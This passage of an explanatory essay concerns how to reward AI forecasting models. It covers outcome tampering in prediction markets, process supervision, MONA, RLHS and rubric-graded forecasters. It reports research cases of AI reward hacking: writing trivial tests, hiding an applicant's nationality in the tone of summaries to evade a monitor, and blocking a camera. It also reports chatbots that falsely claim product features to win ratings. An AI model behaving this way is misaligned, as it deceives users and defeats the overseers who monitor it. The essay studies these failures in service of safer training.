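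This danger may remain even though, as Carlsmith points out, distant rewards provide few data points. A model could hardly learn to plan over years from a handful of examples, but a capable AI might already be able to do so, just as people reached the Moon without having trained on earlier Moon landings. The promised reward would then only have to give it a target. The thought experiment also assumes that the AI can't yet manipulate the owner or take control of the button. Once it can, withholding the reward no longer works, and the first failure may be one that nobody can penalise.

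The value of a longer wait depends on what the model can do during it. If the model made a sealed forecast in December 2026 and then took no further action, waiting an extra year after the trial's result gives it no new opportunities to interfere. The extra year gives the company time to correct errors, but delays the trainer by a year. If the model keeps acting throughout, each extra month also gives it more time to affect the outcome or hide evidence. The trainer could instead train such a model on an overseer's approval of each step, without waiting for later results.

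Longer horizons carry a risk even for models that only forecast, because readers have more time to react. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid-19 forecasters who kept to horizons too short for new public health measures to affect the numbers much. A forecaster of drug trials can't do this, because the horizon depends on how long the trial takes.

### Tampering with the record

The evidence that people will alter a record to win a bet comes from prediction markets, where the outcome can depend on one instrument, map or news report. Three episodes from late 2025 and early 2026 show how easy this may be.

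On 6 April 2026, the temperature sensor at Paris's Charles de Gaulle Airport suddenly rose to 22°C at about seven in the evening, after averaging 18°C that afternoon. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a Polymarket user won $14,000 betting on that temperature. The sensor spiked again on 15 April, and one trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). An analytics firm found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the second spike, and that the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size.

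France's weather service inspected the station and then filed a complaint for tampering, a spokesperson confirmed in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Weather enthusiasts suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but the cause was still unconfirmed in the April reports. The case matters for live training because systems such as FutureWorld use many questions about temperatures, and a model that had correctly predicted 18°C in this case would have been penalized.

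The pressure can also fall on people. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a correspondent for the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count. Fabian describes the response in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (Fabian, 2026). Strangers asked him to write that the missile had been intercepted. Someone circulated a forged email in which he appeared to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. A man who said the report would cost his side $900,000 then threatened him and his family. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one of the messages.

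Fabian didn't change the report. He went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. He worries that other journalists might give in if bettors offered them part of the winnings. A trainer would struggle to detect such a case because the altered article would look like an ordinary correction.

In November 2025, Polymarket was using a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that someone edited the map to show a Russian advance just before the bet resolved, and that the advance later vanished. By then Polymarket had paid the winners, according to Responsible Statecraft. ISW's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an unauthorised edit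 but dates it to the following night and doesn't mention betting, so the link to the bet is plausible but unproven.

In all three cases, people had money at stake, and none involved an AI trained on outcomes. But they show that a source can be reliable for years and then become a target once something depends on it. Forecasting models are also trained on past Polymarket questions, so bettors who tamper with a source can put false outcomes into a training set even if the model is harmless.

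A model could tamper with a record only if it could act on the world, for example by posting online. Future-as-Label hides the forecasts from the resolver, but a model that could publish articles might still plant one for the resolver to find. Limiting the model to read-only search prevents this, but also rules out the same useful actions that a pure forecaster can't take.

Trainers can also make the record harder to corrupt. In Paris, a rule requiring agreement between two nearby sensors would probably have caught both spikes. Polymarket instead switched to a single sensor at another airport. A short delay before settlement would have helped with the map, because the false advance was gone by the next morning. The Institute now marks its map while staff are editing it and adds a notice when the day's version is final, so a resolver can wait for that notice. Requiring agreement leaves more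 claims unsettled, because uncorrupted sources sometimes disagree, and every delay holds up the reward.

For the drug trial, checking two sources may be no better than checking one, because the press release and the stock-exchange filing both come from the company. The company has far more to gain from a reported success than any bettor in Paris had from a warm evening. An independent check would need the trial's underlying data, which the company might not release until months after the announcement, if at all.

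## Judging the reasoning before the outcome is known

A trainer who can't wait nineteen months for the drug company's announcement can reward the model's reasoning instead. This is called process supervision, and it is the main alternative to waiting. An overseer, human or AI, reads the forecast in December 2026, checks where the evidence came from and whether it supports the stated probability, and gives the reward that day.

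### The case for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this approach in a well-known 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation working on AI tools for reasoning. They begin with examples of results that people trust without having seen how similar attempts turned out. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a plan they understood. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can explain how they dated the surrounding sediment.

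Their first premise is that outcome data is missing for many of the most important questions. A company can easily find out whether a video kept people watching, but data on what a vaccine or policy does over decades is expensive or impossible to get. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will become good at persuading people in short conversations long before it becomes good at predicting consequences thirty years away.

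Judging reasoning without knowing the outcome requires a second premise, that people can break long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own (task decomposition). For instance, people can already demonstrate and grade the separate steps of a literature review.

The remaining premise concerns safety. Trainers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a measurement that stands in for it. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to raise the measurement by compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing the job. People may be able to avoid this if they understand what each part of a system does and approve it for reasons they can follow.

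For forecasting, the argument about missing outcomes is stronger than the argument about gaming. It is decisive for a claim about 2056, matters somewhat for the drug trial, and doesn't matter for tomorrow's temperature in Dallas. The argument about gaming applies mainly to models that can influence what they predict. A model can't corrupt a sensor or an institution if it can only read and its forecast stays sealed until the trial ends.

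Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on one measure of success almost always gives better results on that measure. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun would also accept combining this approach with judging decisions in advance. In one of their examples, an AI business adviser imitates decisions that look good to people beforehand, and a predictor of long-term results is used only to choose among decisions that look about equally good.

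### What an overseer can miss

An overseer can reward good reasoning only if they recognise it, and a model may learn to persuade them instead of reasoning well. Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) describes how this could happen gradually. At first the model explains why it proposes a step, which helps the overseer. Since training favours whatever earns higher marks from the overseer, the explanations become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false wherever the overseer can't check them.

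Even an overseer who isn't fooled may be grading qualities that don't predict accuracy. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* examined 150 attempts by advanced AI agents to forecast 30 live Polymarket questions, looking for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. The errors were verified by hand. Attempts with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them.

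The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. The same result is also a reason to doubt the graders. If the errors they catch make no difference to accuracy, penalising them may not improve the forecasts. Thirty questions are too few to tell which interpretation is right, and scoring forecasts only as right or wrong treats a 55% forecast the same as a 95% one.

Approval also limits a model to what the overseer can understand. Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The idea may be excellent, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't distinguish it from many similar proposals that would achieve nothing, unless she redoes much of the work. An overseer has the same difficulty judging a forecast of 80% when the model can't put its grounds into words.

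Byrnes criticises a version of process supervision that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky. In that version, the AI may think privately for hours, but training never rewards it for what its proposals cause in the world. Byrnes agrees that training would then no longer reinforce an AI for gaining money or influence, but he doubts that this removes other dangers. To predict an overseer's verdict, an AI has to anticipate the consequences the overseer will foresee, and it may come to care about those consequences for their own sake.

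He expects a very large loss of capability in future systems, though perhaps none in those of 2023. These views rest on his assumption that advanced AI will plan with a learned model of the world and learn its aims by reinforcement. He also says he worries that his objections have good answers he hasn't found.

Grading individual steps has had mixed results. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many kinds of step reward, including marks from a language model, on logic and algebra problems. None gave a useful training signal at any of three model sizes. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) is more encouraging. It argues that judging a solution is much easier with explicit criteria for the particular problem. For the drug trial, the criteria could require the forecaster to find out how often similar drugs succeed, to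 take the size of the earlier trial from its published report, and to allow for the deadline.

### MONA: rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea of never rewarding consequences into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Suppose an agent takes a series of actions and receives a reward *r*ₜ at step *t*. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at that step to maximise the average of

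*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the task. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single number:

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ.

Here *A*ₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but they approve the action without seeing what it leads to. If an action at step 1 makes it easier to cheat at step 5, the agent gets no credit for that unless the overseer foresaw it and approved. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary one, has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

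MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through several steps that work only in combination and that its designers wouldn't want. In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests and earned a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. When trained with MONA, the model earned a lower reward but wrote better programs.

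In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way did better than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet the monitor found almost no mentions of it.

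It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The MONA version did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

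The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole while a camera watched. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and score twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to optimise over more steps to finish the task. Even with very noisy approval, they could find a number of steps at which it finished the task without cheating.

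Farquhar and colleagues then made the approval depend on results. In the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and they used the quality of that decision as the approval for the summary. The hidden code returned because the frozen copy reacted to the tone of the summaries. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and never on its results.

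That rule conflicts with delayed verification, which rewards results, but the conflict matters mainly for models that act. If a model managed the drug trial's recruitment and the trainer rewarded it for success in 2028, training would reinforce everything that raised the reported result, including tricks spread over many months. A sealed forecast of someone else's trial is a single step that doesn't affect the trial, so it leaves MONA little to prevent.

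Forecasters trained on outcomes could help MONA's overseers, who might want a prediction before approving an expensive step. Farquhar and colleagues allow overseers to consult a prediction market or commission research, but warn that traders in the loan task might notice the hidden code and correctly predict a high reward, leading the overseer to approve the cheating. Overseers therefore have to ask forecasters about the result they want, which may be harder to define than the reward.

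MONA gives up any good strategy that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues use the same example as Byrnes, the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to the tests. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the day and proposed it for much more capable ones.

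### Feedback before and after the consequences

The clearest comparison of early and late feedback comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained small language models to help customers choose products, restaurants and online courses. When shopping for a product, the customer needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot could see the features of the three products on offer. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and rated the chatbot.

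Liang and colleagues measured the real value of the advice separately from the rating. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. To use invented prices, a customer who paid $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

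When the simulated customer gave its rating straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction and lowered real value. In the main experiment, with Llama-2-7B, the average rating ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average real value at −0.71. Since real value can't fall below −1 for any customer, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had the required feature when they did not.

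In the other version, the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before giving its rating. The average rating fell to 0.41 and the real value rose to 0.18. The researchers also had the small chatbot model simulate the consequences itself. Its simulations were less accurate, but the real value still reached 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each person rated the chatbot before and after finding out whether their purchase was suitable.

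| Feedback used in training | Rating before finding out (1 to 5) | Rating after finding out | Average real value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated consequences | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they found out. A trainer who relied on those ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. This is strong evidence against grading advice by how it sounds, at least when the grader can't see the facts.

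Farquhar and colleagues reply that *RLHS* addresses flattery, which takes a single step, and that giving feedback after the consequences are known encourages the multi-step cheating they found in the loan task. Both results can be right, because the two settings differ. Showing evaluators the consequences helps when a model gives one piece of advice and the result is easy to check, but it is riskier when the model takes many actions and can shape the result the evaluator sees.

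Simulating the consequences of a purchase works because the answer already exists. A list of product features shows whether the television has 8K resolution, and the simulation only has to reveal this to the customer. The drug trial has no such list, so a model that simulates it can only draw a result from its own estimate of what is likely.

Suppose the simulator believes that the drug has an 80% chance of success and the true chance is 60% (both invented). If the trainer scores forecasts against simulated results with the Brier score, a forecast *p* has an average penalty of

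(*p* − 0.8)² + 0.16,

which is lowest at 80%. Against real results, the average penalty of that forecast is (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.24 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Running the simulation a million times would only teach the simulator's opinion more precisely.

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulator do limited harm because the chatbot's answers don't affect them, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort anything. That is a good answer to the problem of persuasion, but it doesn't help with ignorance about the drug, which is the reason for waiting.

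### Forecasters trained on graded reasoning

Some developers already train forecasting models on unresolved questions without waiting for the answers. UniPat AI (2026), for example, used a system called Echo to train its model EchoZ. Echo gives the model questions about future events and grades its reasoning against a rubric, a list of criteria with marks for each. The company also objects that grading by outcome can reward lucky guesses.

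Machine Heart's *Echo* still uses outcomes, but to choose the rubric. Language models write possible criteria and mark reasoning from 1 to 5 on each. The system ranks forecasters by these marks, compares that ranking with their ranking on resolved questions, and refines the criteria to bring the two closer together. It does this separately for each subject. The politics rubric has 20 criteria, including one that gives credit for noticing that an expected event hasn't happened and another for separating what politicians post online from what they do.

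This is attractive because a few resolved questions can help grade thousands of open ones. But the search could easily find criteria that fit by luck. UniPat AI's leaderboard has 12 models. If the search depends on ranking that few forecasters, about one in 20 worthless criteria would reach a rank correlation of 0.5 by chance, and an automated search can try a great many criteria.

The published results don't show whether the method works. EchoZ came first on the company's own leaderboard in March 2026 with an Elo rating of 1034.2, compared with 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Elo ratings summarise head-to-head comparisons, and on the usual scale a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of the time. Neither account compares EchoZ with the same model before its training, so the rubric's contribution is unknown.

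*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* provides better evidence because it reports each stage of training. Its forecaster, based on a 35-billion-parameter model, researches a question in segments. After each segment, it summarizes its evidence and current probabilities, then discards the raw search results. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades every segment without access to the outcome.

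The rubric covers five areas: the choice of searches, the handling of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the summary. Each area has three criteria worth 0 to 2 points, and the reward is the average score divided by the maximum. A segment with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, gets −1 whatever else it contains. The researchers first trained the model to imitate examples of this way of working, then trained it on the rubric reward with two algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO.

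| Version | Brier score, 229 ForecastBench questions | Brier score, 126 Polymarket questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric rewards, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After rubric rewards, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |

On ForecastBench, nearly all of the improvement came from the rubric. On the Polymarket questions, most of it came before the rubric was in use, and GRPO then added almost nothing. The best version beat GPT-5.5 on both sets but not the human benchmark of 0.134 on Polymarket. There were few questions, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but the results are still decent evidence that a model can learn to forecast better from grades that don't depend on the outcome.

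The researchers also prove that a good rubric makes the training signal less noisy. For example, a 70% forecast for an event that really has a 70% chance earns a Brier reward of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.21. An ideal rubric would give −0.21 immediately, with no noise. The proof assumes that the rubric is calibrated, meaning its marks equal the average reward the outcome would have brought. A trainer can't check that assumption without waiting for outcomes.

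Han and colleagues, whose FutureWorld system trains on the next day's results, raise a related objection to Echo. They argue that rubric rewards leave a gap between what the trainer rewards and what forecasting is for. But their results don't prove that outcome rewards are better, because their experiments used smaller models and different questions. The fairest test would train two copies of one model on the same live questions, one with a rubric and one with outcomes, and score both on later events. The main results for the 35-billion-parameter forecaster include no copy trained on outcomes.

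### How people respond to each kind of judgement

Psychologists have studied a similar choice in people. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey asked participants to rate the thinking behind medical decisions. In one case, a surgeon operates on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of such patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision higher when they read that the man had survived than when they read that he had died, although the surgeon knew the same things in both versions.

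An overseer who reads the drug forecast after the company's announcement will probably make the mistake of judging its reasoning by the result. The same argument for an 80% chance of success will look wise if the trial succeeds and careless if it fails. Trainers who want to grade reasoning should therefore do it before the outcome is known, even if they don't use the grade until later.

The most relevant human experiment is reported in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017) by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, the quality of their reasoning, both, or neither. The accuracy group forecast better than the reasoning group, and the gap grew over time. But the reasoning group shared their knowledge more effectively, which made other people's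 forecasts more accurate. The group held accountable for both forecast better than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

This result comes from people with months of feedback, so it may not apply to models or to claims that take years to resolve. Still, it suggests that a trainer who wants useful explanations and accurate numbers should reward both.

### Combining the two rewards

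The trainer has to combine the two rewards carefully, because a judge's opinion can pull the forecast away from an honest probability. Suppose a judge thinks that *j* is a reasonable probability for the drug trial and takes off marks for forecasts far from it. The total reward could be

−(*p* − *y*)² − *α*(*p* − *j*)²,

where *p* is the forecast, *y* is the outcome and *α* is the weight of the judge's opinion. If the true chance is *q*, the best forecast is

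(*q* + *αj*) / (1 + *α*).

If the true chance is 60%, the judge favours 80% and the judge's score has a weight of 0.5, the model does best by forecasting 67%. If the judge instead grades only the searches and the use of sources, and those marks don't depend on the final number, the best forecast is still 60%. The rubric for the 35-billion-parameter forecaster includes marks for the probabilities themselves, which would be a poor choice in a combined reward.

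A model can also earn marks for reasoning it hasn't done. *LongTraceRL* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from long documents and gets extra reward for mentioning the people, places and things that matter to the answer. A model could earn this reward by listing every name it finds, so the researchers give it only when the final answer is right. A trainer could do the same for forecasts that resolve tomorrow. For the drug trial, this would mean withholding the marks for reasoning until 2028, which defeats the purpose of giving them early. Checking a random sample of sources is a better safeguard there.

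### A debate settled in two stages

At the end of the debate over the drug trial, one debater put the probability at 80% and the other at 30%, and the judge had no way to choose between them. Much of that debate can still earn a reward in December 2026. The following arrangement is an untested sketch with invented numbers.

In the first stage, the judge checks the claims that existing evidence can settle. Suppose the first debater says that the earlier trial had 400 patients, but the judge opens the report and finds 140. The second debater says that nine out of ten similar drugs have failed, but an assistant counts 30 similar drugs, of which 18 failed. Both debaters lose marks for a false statement, and the trainer can use those marks immediately.

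The judge can also check whether each debater is consistent, even without knowing anything about drugs. For example, it is incoherent to give the trial a 70% chance of success by June 2028 and only a 60% chance by December 2028, since the later deadline includes the earlier one. The judge could also ask the second debater, before anyone counts the failed drugs, what probability they would give if only 60% had failed. If the debater answers 45%, and the count does come out at 60%, they need a good reason to stay at 30%.

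The debaters now disagree only about how well a result from 140 patients will hold up in a larger trial. The judge doesn't rule on this. Each debater seals a final probability without seeing the other's, and the debate ends. Suppose the debaters have moved to 65% and 45%.

The second stage takes place when the company reports. Each debater's reward is its opponent's Brier score minus its own, so the more accurate forecast earns a positive reward. If the trial succeeds, the debater at 65% gains

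(1 − 0.45)² − (1 − 0.65)² = 0.18

and the other loses as much. If the trial fails, the debater at 65% loses 0.22. Its average reward is positive only if the true chance of success is above 55%, halfway between the two forecasts. Neither debater can change the other's sealed number, so each does best by reporting its honest probability, however well or badly it argued.

The judge should also record a probability before and after the debate. Suppose the judge goes from 50% to 58%. If the trial succeeds, the judge's penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.18, and if it fails, the penalty rises to 0.34. A few hundred trials could show whether judges generally forecast better after hearing a debate, but one trial can't.

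Debaters may still choose points that are easy to win but hardly matter. To discourage this, the judge can ask both debaters in advance how far each disputed fact would move their forecasts, and give more marks for the facts that would move them most. This relies on the debaters' own estimates, but the judge can check them against how far the forecasts move once the facts are settled.

### When to judge and when to wait

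The choice depends on whether the answer already exists, how long it will take to arrive, and whether the model can influence it. These recommendations are inferences from the evidence above, and the one on long forecasts is the least certain.

| What the model produces | When to reward it | How |
|---|---|---|
| A statement about existing evidence, such as the size of the earlier trial | Now | Check all such statements or a random sample |
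| A sealed forecast that resolves within days or weeks | Wait | Score the probability against the outcome |
| A sealed forecast that resolves in a year or more | Both | Grade the searches and sources now, and score the probability later |
| Advice whose result is already on record, such as a product's features | Now, after revealing the result | Show the evaluator the facts before asking for a rating |
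| A series of actions that could shape the result | Now | Approve each step on its expected value, and pass no later reward back |
| A debate about a future event | Both | Settle facts and consistency now, and score the sealed probabilities later |
| A claim that no event will settle | Now | Grade the reasoning, since no outcome will ever correct the grade |

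## Testing whether the training carries over to claims no outcome will settle

Nobody will ever observe whether the First World War would have happened without Russia's mobilisation, or how much good a group of researchers would have done with a different agenda, so delayed verification can't reward a model for its answers to such questions. But a model that has learned to forecast thousands of trials, elections and court rulings accurately, and to report what it believes about them, might also answer accurately and honestly when nobody can check. A trainer who relies on this needs evidence from elsewhere, because no outcome will ever expose the model's mistakes on these questions.

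### What might carry over

Calibration might carry over to other subjects, but only if the model is similarly overconfident about them. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time when it gives 90% confidence, and training lowers that confidence to 75% (invented numbers). If the model was already right 90% of the time when it gave 90% confidence about history, the same change would make its confidence about history less accurate.

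Good use of evidence should carry over more widely, because asking how often similar things have happened and whether a source might be wrong helps with almost any question. But in training, a model also learns rules of thumb that hold only for the claims in the training set, such as the rule that big institutions rarely carry out an announced plan within three months.

Honest reporting is harder to assess. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only when a claim is eventually scored, and claims that never will be are often easy to recognise, such as those about what would have happened or about a lost document. A model that reported its real estimate whenever an outcome might arrive, and otherwise told readers what they wanted to hear, would earn exactly the same rewards as a model that was always honest. The training scores therefore can't confirm that honesty carries over. It may well do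 so, because nothing in the training favours treating the two kinds of claim differently, and a single habit may be simpler to learn than two.

### When the record differs from the truth

A model can also learn what people record instead of what is true. In an invented case, 20 out of 100 drugs damage the heart, but trial reports mention the damage for only 12 of them, because doctors blame the rest on the patients' age. A trainer asks whether each drug damages the heart, and the resolver takes the answer from the trial report. If the model can't tell the drugs apart, the correct forecast is 20% for each. But a forecast of 20% has an average Brier penalty of 0.112, and a forecast of 12% has one of 0.106, so training favours a model that predicts the reports.

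Suppose a company abandons a similar drug before any trial and destroys its samples. The right probability that the drug would have damaged hearts is still 20%, but the trained model will probably give 12%, and there will be no report to correct it.

The trainer can avoid penalising truthful answers by asking whether the report will mention heart damage. A model that understands both drugs and doctors can then answer 12% to that question and 20% when asked whether there is actual heart damage. But a model that can only predict reports also answers 12% and earns the same reward. To tell the two models apart, the trainer needs a better check on some cases, such as later heart scans of a random sample of patients.

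### OpenForecaster outside forecasting

The most direct evidence on carry-over in a language model comes from OpenForecaster, which Chandak and colleagues trained mainly on questions from the news. They tested it, without articles to consult, on three sets of questions unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which resemble university exams. Its calibration improved on all three. They suggest using the improved calibration to reduce false statements, for example by having the model answer "I do not know" when its confidence is below 10%.

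This is good evidence that calibration learned from news events can extend to science and general knowledge. It is weaker evidence about claims nobody can settle, because every exam question has a recorded answer. A model can also be well calibrated while knowing very little.

Forecasting skill carried over poorly between types of question. Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and another on 20,000 questions with written answers, then tested both on written answers. On their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, the untrained model scored −0.009. Training on written answers raised this to 0.086, but training on yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. The form of the question may not explain the whole gap, because the yes-or-no questions came from a prediction market and the others from *Forbes* articles. Still, if skill hardly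 carries over between two sets of questions that events have settled, a trainer shouldn't assume that it carries over to questions about what would have happened.

The results over time are a little more encouraging. Scores fell gradually for both trained and untrained models over the four months the test covered, but the trained models kept their lead. Four months is a short period to extrapolate from.

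### Human forecasts over decades

Research on human forecasters covers much longer periods, but there is surprisingly little of it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and could learn little from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Few came with probabilities, and as far as he could tell, even the researchers behind the most prominent studies had never checked their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, which made superforecasters well known, mostly used horizons of one to six months.

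*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) has the best data since then. In 1988 and 1997, researchers asked specialists and non-specialists how likely various countries were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 all the outcomes were known.

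On nuclear weapons, the specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. When specialists gave an event a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with the forecast horizon. So expertise can improve forecasts over 25 years, but it did so in only one of the two subjects. The samples were small (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

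The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance of nuclear war. For the next 25 years, specialists on nuclear proliferation gave an average of 11% and the others gave 18%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. For 100 years, the specialists said 40% and the others 42%. Those figures are so close that giving the specialists more weight would barely change the estimate, even if their skill does extend that far.

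A larger study tested whether short-run accuracy can show whose long-run estimates to trust. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some of them up to 2100. The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

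Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on the resolved questions, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat the simple methods of assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

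The Institute then compared each person's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion had moved neither side much.

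A correlation near zero doesn't prove that skill fails to carry over. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters could have the same average estimate while the accurate ones were individually closer to the truth. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill only roughly, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But the result does show that, in this group, a trainer couldn't have improved the long-run estimates by finding the best short-run forecasters and adopting their views.

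### Training a judge on resolved claims

A trainer could instead collect thousands of resolved claims, along with the forecasts and reasoning that people or models gave at the time, and train a judge to predict each forecast's eventual score. The judge can then score forecasts on any claim immediately, including claims that will never resolve. Echo takes a step in this direction by using resolved questions to choose the criteria in its rubrics.

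The method assumes that whatever makes a forecast accurate on resolved claims also makes it accurate on the rest. The tournament suggests how this could go wrong. Assuming no change did well over three years, so a judge trained on those outcomes could easily learn to mark down any forecast of change. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each year. Over one year, "it won't happen" is right 99 times out of 100. Over a century, if the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is

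1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

A judge that kept its one-year habits would penalise the correct long-run forecast.

The judge also can't correct an error that it shares with the forecaster. If both learned about heart damage from trial reports, the judge will give the forecaster's 12% high marks. Once the forecaster trains against the judge, it will also learn any style of argument that the judge overrates. Outcomes eventually expose these errors, but only on resolved claims, and the trainer can then retrain the judge. The trainer should therefore keep resolved claims in the mix and stop using the judge if its marks no longer predict the scores on those claims.

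### Checking forecasts for consistency

A trainer can also look for contradictions between forecasts, as the judge did in the debate over the drug trial. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten tests for this. The simplest, negation, requires the probabilities of a claim and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another test covers conditional probabilities. If a model gives the drug trial a 60% chance of success, and the drug a 50% chance of approval if the trial succeeds, it should give a 30% chance to both happening.

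To measure how badly a set of forecasts fails, Paleka and colleagues calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it. If a model gives probability *p* to a claim and *q* to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* + *q* = 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a test.

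They compared these scores with accuracy on questions that had resolved, some from prediction platforms and some written from news articles. They also wrote 3,000 sets of related questions that will resolve by 2028. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on the 2028 questions before and after training. The table combines both results for six of the ten tests. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores.

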